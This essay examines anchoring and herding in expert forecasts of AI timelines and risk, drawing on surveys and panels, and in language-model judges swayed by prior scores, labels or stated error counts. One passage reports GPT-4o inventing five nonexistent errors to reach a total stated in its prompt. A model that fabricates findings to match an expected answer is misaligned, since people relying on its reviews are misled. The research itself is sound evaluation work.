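Dalkey concluded that discussion usually made group estimates worse, which seems to contradict this result, but his evidence was weak. On 13 of 20 questions, groups of five that exchanged anonymous answers were more accurate than groups of five that talked. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

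Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which teams of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some teams used Delphi and others used any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate in 13 cases and the others in two. When the teams met to discuss some of the forecasts, the Delphi teams' answers got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other teams' answers improved in six of nine. Discussion may help less once people have learned from one another's estimates, but nine cases per method are far too few to establish that.

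### Why some groups improve and others don't

A small example shows how the result depends on who revises. Suppose a jar holds 500 sweets, and Ann guesses 100, Ben 200 and Carla 480, so their mean guess is 260. In every row of the table, those who revise move halfway toward the number they see.

| Who moves | Final guesses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, toward the mean | 180, 230, 370 | 260 |
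| Ann and Ben, toward the mean | 180, 230, 480 | 297 |
| Ben and Carla, toward the mean | 100, 230, 370 | 233 |
| Ann and Ben, toward Carla | 290, 340, 480 | 370 |
| Ben and Carla, toward Ann | 100, 150, 290 | 180 |

The gap between the highest and lowest guesses shrinks in all five rows, but the final mean ranges from 180 to 370. The group improves if Carla, who is the most accurate, holds her position or if the others can see only her answer, and it gets worse if Ann does the same. An observer who doesn't know how many sweets there are could not tell from the convergence whether the group had improved or got worse.

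In the decentralised groups that Becker and colleagues studied, people behaved more like Carla than like Ann. Dalkey found a related pattern in 1968: how much students revised depended on how far their first answer was from the truth as well as from the median. People evidently have some sense of how much they know about calories or telephones. But Bolger and Wright's warning about status applies here, because a senior panelist may hold her position out of habit or pride and pull the group toward her error.

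How often people revise their judgments is also a poor guide to whether they are learning. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call an opinion change "virtuous" if it makes a judgment more accurate. In a forecasting experiment, they varied how many other opinions people saw. This number affected how likely people were to revise, but not how much their accuracy improved.

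The effect of feedback also depends on whether people see reasons or only numbers. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) found that adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback improved accuracy and led people to change more of their answers. Adding more detailed statistics about the group's answers did not improve accuracy. People in the Buenos Aires groups could also offer facts and question one another's reasoning, while the Zurich students saw only numbers. Reasons are not essential, though, since Becker and colleagues found improvement when people exchanged only estimates.

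Most of these experiments used lay participants and questions with known answers, and most participants finished within minutes or hours. Dalkey thought that group revision affected forecasts much as it affected answers to almanac questions, but he wanted better-controlled tests of that assumption. Becker's groups became more accurate because the people who held their positions most firmly tended to be closest to the truth. That tendency is the most doubtful part of applying these results to AI risk. People have estimated quantities and prices all their lives and have often found out how wrong they were, but no expert has had such feedback on AI catastrophes, so there is little reason to expect the experts who hold most firmly to their estimates to be the most accurate.

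## Repeated surveys and panels on AI timelines and risk

Expert opinion on AI timelines has shifted unevenly. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the date in the main forecast hardly changed for six years and then became 13 years earlier in a single year.

### A date that stood still and then jumped

The survey covers two milestones that sound almost the same. The first is machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the year by which respondents, in aggregate, saw a 50% chance of each.

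| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The move from 2061 to 2060 looks like anchoring, but very few of the 2022 respondents had an earlier answer of their own to repeat. The rest could have repeated the published one. Respondents could also have been right to keep nearly the same date, if AI had advanced about as fast as researchers expected in 2016. *2022 ai expert survey results* notes that the time remaining had fallen by about eight years, from 45 to 37, so respondents were not simply repeating "45 years".

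Forecasts of nearer milestones suggest that respondents paid little attention to recent evidence. Alexander compared the answers on 32 of them, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Some of the milestones had already been reached. A program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which respondents had put four to ten years away.

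Alexander suspects that respondents follow something like Platt's Law and choose a number of years that sounds right, such as "about six years" for a problem that is hard but not hopeless. This could explain why the 2016 forecasts at first looked so good, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late, while all nine milestones that Alexander could grade against the 2022 forecasts came sooner than expected.

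The 13-year jump in 2023 was statistically significant. The organisers had widened their pool from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues answered much like those from the old ones. Since the previous survey, ChatGPT had appeared and two widely publicised open letters had warned about AI. Respondents could have been reacting to new evidence or to a change in public mood, and the survey cannot separate the two. Oddly, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents seem to have changed their views about the distant future more than about the steps leading to it.

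The forecast for occupations moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Anchoring would produce repeated moves in the same direction, so it does not explain this reversal. With only three rounds and mostly different people in each, chance may explain much of it.

Changes in who replies can also move a median. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and they expected human-level AI sooner. If more of them replied in the next round, the median date would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind. Dropout partway through is a smaller worry, since 95% of those who answered any question finished.

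A fourth round followed in 2024, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Its forecast for mathematics was still too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

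### A steady 5%

Estimates of extinction risk have moved much less than timeline estimates. According to AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad has been at least 5% in every round. In 2023 the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so evidently many people arrive at this number without much study.

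Researchers disagree widely, even though the median has stayed steady. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) examines the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to one version of the question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so any influence researchers have had on one another has not brought their answers close together. Language models that answered the same question varied only a fifth as much.

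The median may stay the same between surveys because many respondents choose the same round number. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 25% answer exactly 5% and 35% answer above 5%. The median is 5%, and it will rise only if more than 15% of respondents move from 5% or less to above 5%. If 10% of respondents really changed their minds in this way, the median would still be 5%.

### Anchors inside the questions

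If people had settled beliefs, the survey's two forms of the question, one fixing the year and the other the probability, would produce matching answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023, which did not match. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the median respondent said 20 years. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median answer reached 50% only for a horizon of 40 years.

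The organisers assigned the forms at random, so the wording must have caused most of this difference. After they fitted curves to all the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away for one form and 34 for the other. The form of the question therefore mattered more than the year of the survey. But the form did not cause the jump in 2023, because both rounds used both forms, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

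Anchoring could explain the gap. A respondent who was thinking of 15 years may take a question about 40 years as a hint that 40 is a sensible horizon. But people may also hesitate to write down very high probabilities, which would lower their answers for distant years even without an anchor.

The gap between the two milestones is even larger. In every round, the date for automating all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. Respondents asked about occupations first date the automation of four particular jobs, then of a job they think would be among the last to be automated, so they have just given a distant date when they reach the main question. The organisers do not know whether this causes the gap. It may also arise because only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues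 without serious disruption, or because some people see a real difference between tasks and occupations.

Analysts' choices affect which figure later respondents are likely to have read. When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation milestones and used medians throughout, the 50% date became 2073 instead of 2047. He also found that others had reported the earlier, task-based date far more widely than the occupation-based one. If a published date is anchoring today's experts, it is probably the task-based one.

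The wording of a question can change estimates of very small probabilities by orders of magnitude. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critical post from November 2025, describes an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percent gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that this is a problem with measuring small probabilities and should not be confused with framing in general. The examples and the answer format changed together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from anchoring on the examples. Still, a median that stays at 5% over several surveys is less informative if a different answer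 format would have produced a different number.

### Four months of argument

Unlike survey respondents, who answer alone, the 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months to persuade one another. They first forecast alone, then in teams of people with the same background, then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally after reading another team's arguments. For questions that nobody can score for decades, the organisers asked participants to predict the others' answers.

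At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. According to the tournament's report, few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

Herding or successful persuasion would have narrowed this gap. One reason it persisted is that none of the disputed events could be settled in four months, so participants exchanged arguments but received hardly any new facts. Each side also had grounds for discounting the other. A superforecaster could suspect that people choose to work on AI risk because they already fear it, and an expert could reply that a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technology without precedent.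 Someone who fully accepts such a reason learns nothing from the other side's forecast and can keep their own without being anchored. An anchored participant would also have kept their forecast, so the final forecasts cannot show which participants were anchored. They do show that months of contact and financial incentives to persuade need not lead to convergence.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both the experts and the superforecasters had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. The experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

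Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and good short-term forecasters did not have distinctive views on extinction. The check therefore weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters over the other group on the pace of AI, but it doesn't show which group's estimate of the danger is more accurate.

### The same panelists nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to a direct test because it can follow individuals. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale on which credit cards rank as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as a technology of the century (8) and agriculture as a technology of the millennium (9). The Forecasting Research Institute then calculated each group's average expected level, using only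 people who had answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

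These results fit both anchoring and stable belief. Suppose a panelist raised her forecast by 0.2 over those nine months. The news may have justified a rise of one full point, but she gave her old answer an extra weight of 0.8. Or the news may have justified a rise of only 0.2, and she judged it correctly. Her two forecasts would be the same in either case. A third wave would help, because without further news she would rise by another 0.16 in the first case and stay where she was in the second. The test for predictable revisions needs at least two revisions from each person, and two waves provide only one.

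Outside evidence does not settle the matter either. AI beat most benchmark forecasts during this period, which suggests that a larger rise was justified. But the question was about AI's impact on society, and Todd notes that, as most forecasters had expected, large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared.

The 74% figure is also weaker evidence of stubbornness than it seems. One point on the scale separates electricity from agriculture, so a panelist could change their answer considerably, from 7.5 to 8.5, and still count as having stayed close.

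The other 26% may not have changed their minds at all. If each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, roughly 26% of people with fixed opinions would give a second answer more than a point away from their first. Some carelessness is likely. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own forecasts there "rushed". Random errors also produce moves toward the middle that look like herding, an effect called regression to the mean.

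Dropout could distort the comparison too. Nearly 400 experts and superforecasters took part in the panel's first three waves, so about a third of them are missing from the matched group. Matching keeps departures from creating a false change in the average, but people who keep answering may follow AI more closely than those who stop, and so may update more.

Panelists could look up earlier forecasts, but it is unclear whether the questionnaire displayed them. This matters a good deal for anchoring, because a forecast shown on the screen is harder to ignore than one a panelist entered nine months ago and would have to look up.

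The panel shows some convergence. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, records that "technology of the century" was also the headline answer of the first wave. The panelists therefore moved toward the answer that the institute had publicised.

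Herding cannot explain all of this. If the two groups had only been copying each other, the experts would have moved down toward the superforecasters, but they moved up. The superforecasters ended at 7.89, slightly above where the experts had started, so they would not have risen that far even if they had fully adopted the experts' published average. Something else pushed both groups upward, and news about AI is the obvious candidate. Herding could still have contributed to the superforecasters' larger rise.

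The people who started above the headline answer would provide a better test, because good news about AI should have kept their answers where they were or raised them, while herding should have lowered them. Some people's answers did fall by more than a point, but regression to the mean would also lower the highest answers, so the institute would first need to know how much random error the answers contain.

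The gap between the experts' and the public's answers grew over time from 0.68 to 0.81 points. The public could read the same published results, so access to the group's answer did not by itself produce agreement.

Another question from the spring wave shows how forecasts can cluster even when forecasters don't confer. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the same groups predicted the year in which AI would manage eight-hour tasks, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2037. The groups may have agreed on the first question because they all started from the current record, or because eight months leaves less room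 for disagreement than a decade. Either way, they were too cautious, because before the survey closed, a new measurement had put the record at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Catastrophic risk in two imagined worlds

In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. The median expert answered as follows.

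| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For the two later dates, the panelists' risk estimates are five times as high under rapid progress. This ratio may be unreliable, because a panelist who has just written 2% for one scenario may adjust from that number when answering for the other, and her second answer could be too close to the first. The organisers could check this by giving some panelists only one of the two scenarios.

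Experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, higher than the LEAP experts' estimate for either world. The two projects recruited different people and asked different questions, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone lowered their estimate. Still, it gives no sign that experts as a group have become more pessimistic after four years of unexpectedly fast progress.

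Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters' estimate was higher than the experts', so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk do not reflect a general habit of playing down the dangers of AI.

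Panelists were not asked for these figures in any earlier wave, so the figures are a baseline and cannot yet show anchoring or herding. The institute has published them, so panelists will be able to read them before any repeat.

### When the question is what the panel will say

The November 2025 post criticized another question in LEAP's first wave. That question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The post made two objections, one about anchoring and one about what the answers meant.

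First, the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Because no option described stagnation, someone who expected very little progress had to choose a scenario with a lot of it. They might also conclude that well-informed people considered this the minimum.

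The panel researcher replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond both ends of the range, that a short list of scenarios keeps the survey manageable, and that other LEAP questions allow for a wider range of futures. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. The options were defensible, given the researcher's reply, but they may still have influenced the panelists' answers. To test this, the organisers would have to give a random part of the panel a different set of scenarios.

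The second objection was that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But these answers don't show how likely a forecaster thinks rapid progress is. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be mixed, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23%. Another forecaster might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. He would answer 23% if he reported the average of these two outcomes, but zero if he reported the more likely one.

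The researcher defended the method as a way to reward people for forecasts that can never be checked against an official statistic. The institute nevertheless reworded its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI.

The revision corrects the description of the result, but this type of question is still unsuitable for detecting herding, because moving toward the panel's opinion can be good forecasting. In spring 2026, the institute asked whether most panelists will one day agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. These answers are actual probabilities and dates, but they still depend on the panel's judgment as well as the technology.

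### Too slow, and then suddenly sooner

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. Only the heads of AI companies had typically been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own LEAP forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

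Todd's explanation for his early mistakes resembles partial adjustment. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether the new pace would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That may have been reasonable with so little data. An anchored forecaster would have made the same mistake and kept making it, but Todd reports that he had corrected it by the end of 2025.

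The other forecasters' misses do not prove herding or anchoring either, since a single acceleration in AI could have caused most of them. The forecasters had also disagreed with each other. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the LEAP experts in 2025 gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

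Some forecasters had instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described an explosive acceleration of AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the AI Futures Project's timelines had shortened only slightly.

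In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even the member with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

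Two groups that shorten their timelines within weeks of each other may look like they are herding even if each is responding to evidence. The AI Futures Project named the evidence that led it to shorten its timeline. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that about 80% of this acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A forecaster who had read METR's estimate but nobody else's timeline could have reached an earlier date by the same reasoning.

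The sequence of revisions also looks more like a response to new evidence than like habit. The group moved its forecasts away from its 2027 scenario when progress fell behind it, hardly changed them in August, and changed them sharply in November, once the estimate appeared. Anchoring on the previous forecast would have made the November change smaller. The group may have anchored on the older scenario, since its forecasts returned to the year in the scenario's title and it compared the new evidence with that scenario. But METR's result did not depend on that comparison.

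Shared evidence does not rule out herding. The members of the AI Futures Project work together and published one joint update, so outsiders cannot see what each would have said alone. Sentinel's forecasters could have read METR's estimate, the joint update or both. Their new date is later than 2027, so they did not copy that date, but herding usually looks like a partial move toward another group's date. Private forecasts that each person recorded after reading METR's estimate, but before reading anyone else's reaction, would have helped to distinguish herding from the effect of shared evidence.

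Even if nobody copied anyone, the revisions should not count as two independent confirmations. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, all the forecasts that relied on the estimate will be too early for the same reason. By January 2028 anyone will be able to check whether the superhuman researcher has arrived, but the estimates of catastrophe by 2100 will still be unresolved.

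## What an earlier score does to a model judge

Researchers can directly measure how an earlier score affects a model judge by running the judge with and without that score in its prompt. They have to infer the effect on an expert from a series of revisions, because they cannot make her forget her earlier answer.

### The same text with and without an old score

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts covered summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with five of each. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the texts, with instructions to aim for "competent but not exceptional" quality.

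Each judge scored every text under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, excluding passing scores because a text that passes in a real pipeline does not return to the judge. The text was the same in all three conditions, and the prior score contained no information about its quality. The judge had no way of knowing this, since the prompt presented the score as genuine.

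The researchers repeated each combination 100 times at four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The 192,000 attempts produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
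| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, and the two increases in the pass rate could be due to chance. A small shift can change many decisions when texts are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07 points, but its pass rate fell by almost six percentage points. Claude's average change is the least certain, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied so much between texts.

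Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the three Llama models, the smallest one's scores changed most and the middle one's least, while scores from two of the best-known commercial models fell the most of all. Scores also fell by 0.23 points where the average without metadata was between 3 and 4.5, so the falls do not arise only because texts already scoring close to 5 have little room to rise.

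The effect on code review was weak. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Firmer evidence in the code itself may not explain the difference, because factual answers should also give a judge firm evidence, and they had the largest fall.

### The presence of a score and its value

People adjust too little from a number they are given. If model judges did the same, a lower prior score would produce a lower new one, but GPT-4.1 did not show this pattern on a piece of creative writing that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely. It gave the text 5.00 on average without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt labeled it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

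The fall in GPT-4.1's score hardly depended on the value of the prior score. If the model had been blending the prior score with its own judgment, a fall of that size would have required giving the prior score a weight of about a quarter. The model would then have scored the text at about 4.0 after a prior score of 1.0, and about 4.7 after a prior score of 3.9. The researchers looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the first digit of its answer. Without metadata, it gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With metadata, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100%, whichever prior score the prompt contained. This check could have missed a small effect, since the first digit doesn't show whether a score is 4.3 or 4.6.

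The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the sign that the text had already failed, because prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 both mean that an earlier judge rejected it. The attempt number could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score, and some prior scores above the pass mark.

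The pattern also varied between models and texts. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the metadata. On a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1 itself behaved much more like a person who adjusts too little. Each extra point in the prior score raised its new score by 0.27 points. A weight of 0.27 on the prior score would have lowered its average by 0.47 points in this test, close to the actual drop of 0.43.

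### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested whether an earlier verdict affects a choice between categories. They used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled half of the messages correctly. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages again.

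GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 messages that the older classifier had got wrong when it saw no earlier label, and 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. Even without the label, it made the same mistake as the classifier on 66% of these messages, so agreement between the two models was weak evidence that either was right. With the label in the prompt, it made the same mistake on 82%.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the older classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

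### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two prompts meant to reduce the effect of an earlier score on GPT-4.1's judgment of the relativity summary. One required the judge to give evidence on each criterion before scoring. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and any sign that the text was a revision.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
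|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither remedy stopped the score from falling. Step-by-step reasoning made the fall larger and increased the influence of the prior score's value. The warning removed that influence, but the score still fell by about as much as before. A developer who tested the warning only by comparing low prior scores with high ones would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

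The warning worked better on the marketing messages. Where the older classifier had been right, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label, and only 4.3% of its correct answers switched to that label. Where the older classifier had been wrong, GPT-4.1's correction rate still fell from 29.7% to 22.5% when it saw the label. With step-by-step reasoning, 13.4% of correct answers switched, and the overall loss of accuracy was not clearly different from that under the standard prompt.

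These results come from one model, one summary and one set of messages, but other experiments also give little reason to rely on instructions to prevent anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed its effect when models estimated quantities.

Models built to reason at length before answering may be somewhat more resistant to anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, and others began with an irrelevant statement, such as one about where a slot machine had stopped. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect ranged from 22% to 61% across the models, and two reasoning models had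 the lowest shares.

Those two models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions within the same model families and found that the reasoning version was never less biased than the ordinary one. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its effect on all five test questions, but five questions were too few for the reduction to be statistically significant. When used as a judge, DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models that did well in Huang's test, still gave scores 0.27 points lower when shown a prior score.

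### Newer models and numbers that are too high

The eight judges are now more than a year old, and none was given a prior score above the pass mark. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) covers both gaps with a different task. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, and the prompt stated a specific number of errors, sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low.

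The high version of the prompt gave a number four errors above the low version. From the low version to the high one, the reported count rose by 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, but when the prompt gave the high number, it reported exactly that number every time. In one passage with four errors, the older GPT-4o reached a stated total of six by finding one real error and inventing five.

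The value of the number clearly mattered. But Yang acknowledges that the models may have been following an instruction, since the prompt stated the number as a fact. Giving models the true count greatly improved their totals but only slightly improved their corrections. Similarly, a model judge that learned an earlier safety review had found six hazards might also report six, and the agreement would look reassuring even if they weren't the same six.

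Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models on factual questions. The prompt included a number 1.5 times too high or too low and attributed it either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The effect was scored from 0, if the model ignored the number, to 1, if its estimates moved fully with it. Random numbers only slightly affected GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.95.

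Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one. This reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

The newest models may have resisted anchoring partly because they could already answer the questions. Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the formal anchoring tests because a preliminary check showed that it could already answer too many of them. A model that can recall a mountain's height can ignore a wrong figure for it, but there is no known figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Resistance on factual questions is therefore weak evidence of resistance on AI risk.

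### Where anchoring happens inside a model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that transmit an anchor's influence. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to later ones. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some of these results from one run into the other, and check which ones change the answer.

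For ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had shown anchoring, Huang and colleagues found that signals from the anchor affected the answer only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises while the model is still combining words that belong together, before more abstract processing.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributes to anchoring. In Llama models, the important connections were mostly in earlier layers, but in Qwen models they were in the middle and later ones.

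Their experiment also included a kind of control that the study of judges lacked. One version of each prompt mentioned a slot machine that had stopped on a number, and the other had a string of Xs in place of the number. In all four models, low numbers lowered the answers and high numbers raised them, so an irrelevant number can shift a model's answers by itself. The models were small and chose among nine possible answers to factual questions, so the result doesn't establish why GPT-4.1's scores fell.

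Low and high anchors worked in much the same way inside each model. About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for both, and the set identified with low anchors explained the effect of high anchors almost as well. This is some reason to expect a high earlier score to raise a judge's rating, but only if the judge is responding to the number and not to the news of a rejection. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a fix that targets particular connections might stop working after further training.

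### Several rounds in a row

When a pipeline repeats, it matters whether judges respond to the value of an earlier score or to its presence. Suppose a draft deserves 4.25, but the first judge mistakenly gives it 3.0. If each later judge gives the previous score a weight of 0.27, the next scores are 3.91 and 4.16, so the draft passes on the third attempt. If each later judge instead takes off 0.43 points because the draft has failed before, the draft gets 3.82 every time and never passes. The 0.27 and 0.43 come from GPT-4.1's results on the relativity summary, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run such a chain.

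There is little direct evidence on successive rounds. Huang and colleagues gave two models an extra turn to improve their answers while the anchor was still in the conversation. The share of questions with anchoring rose from 35% to 38% for one model and from 40% to 48% for the other.

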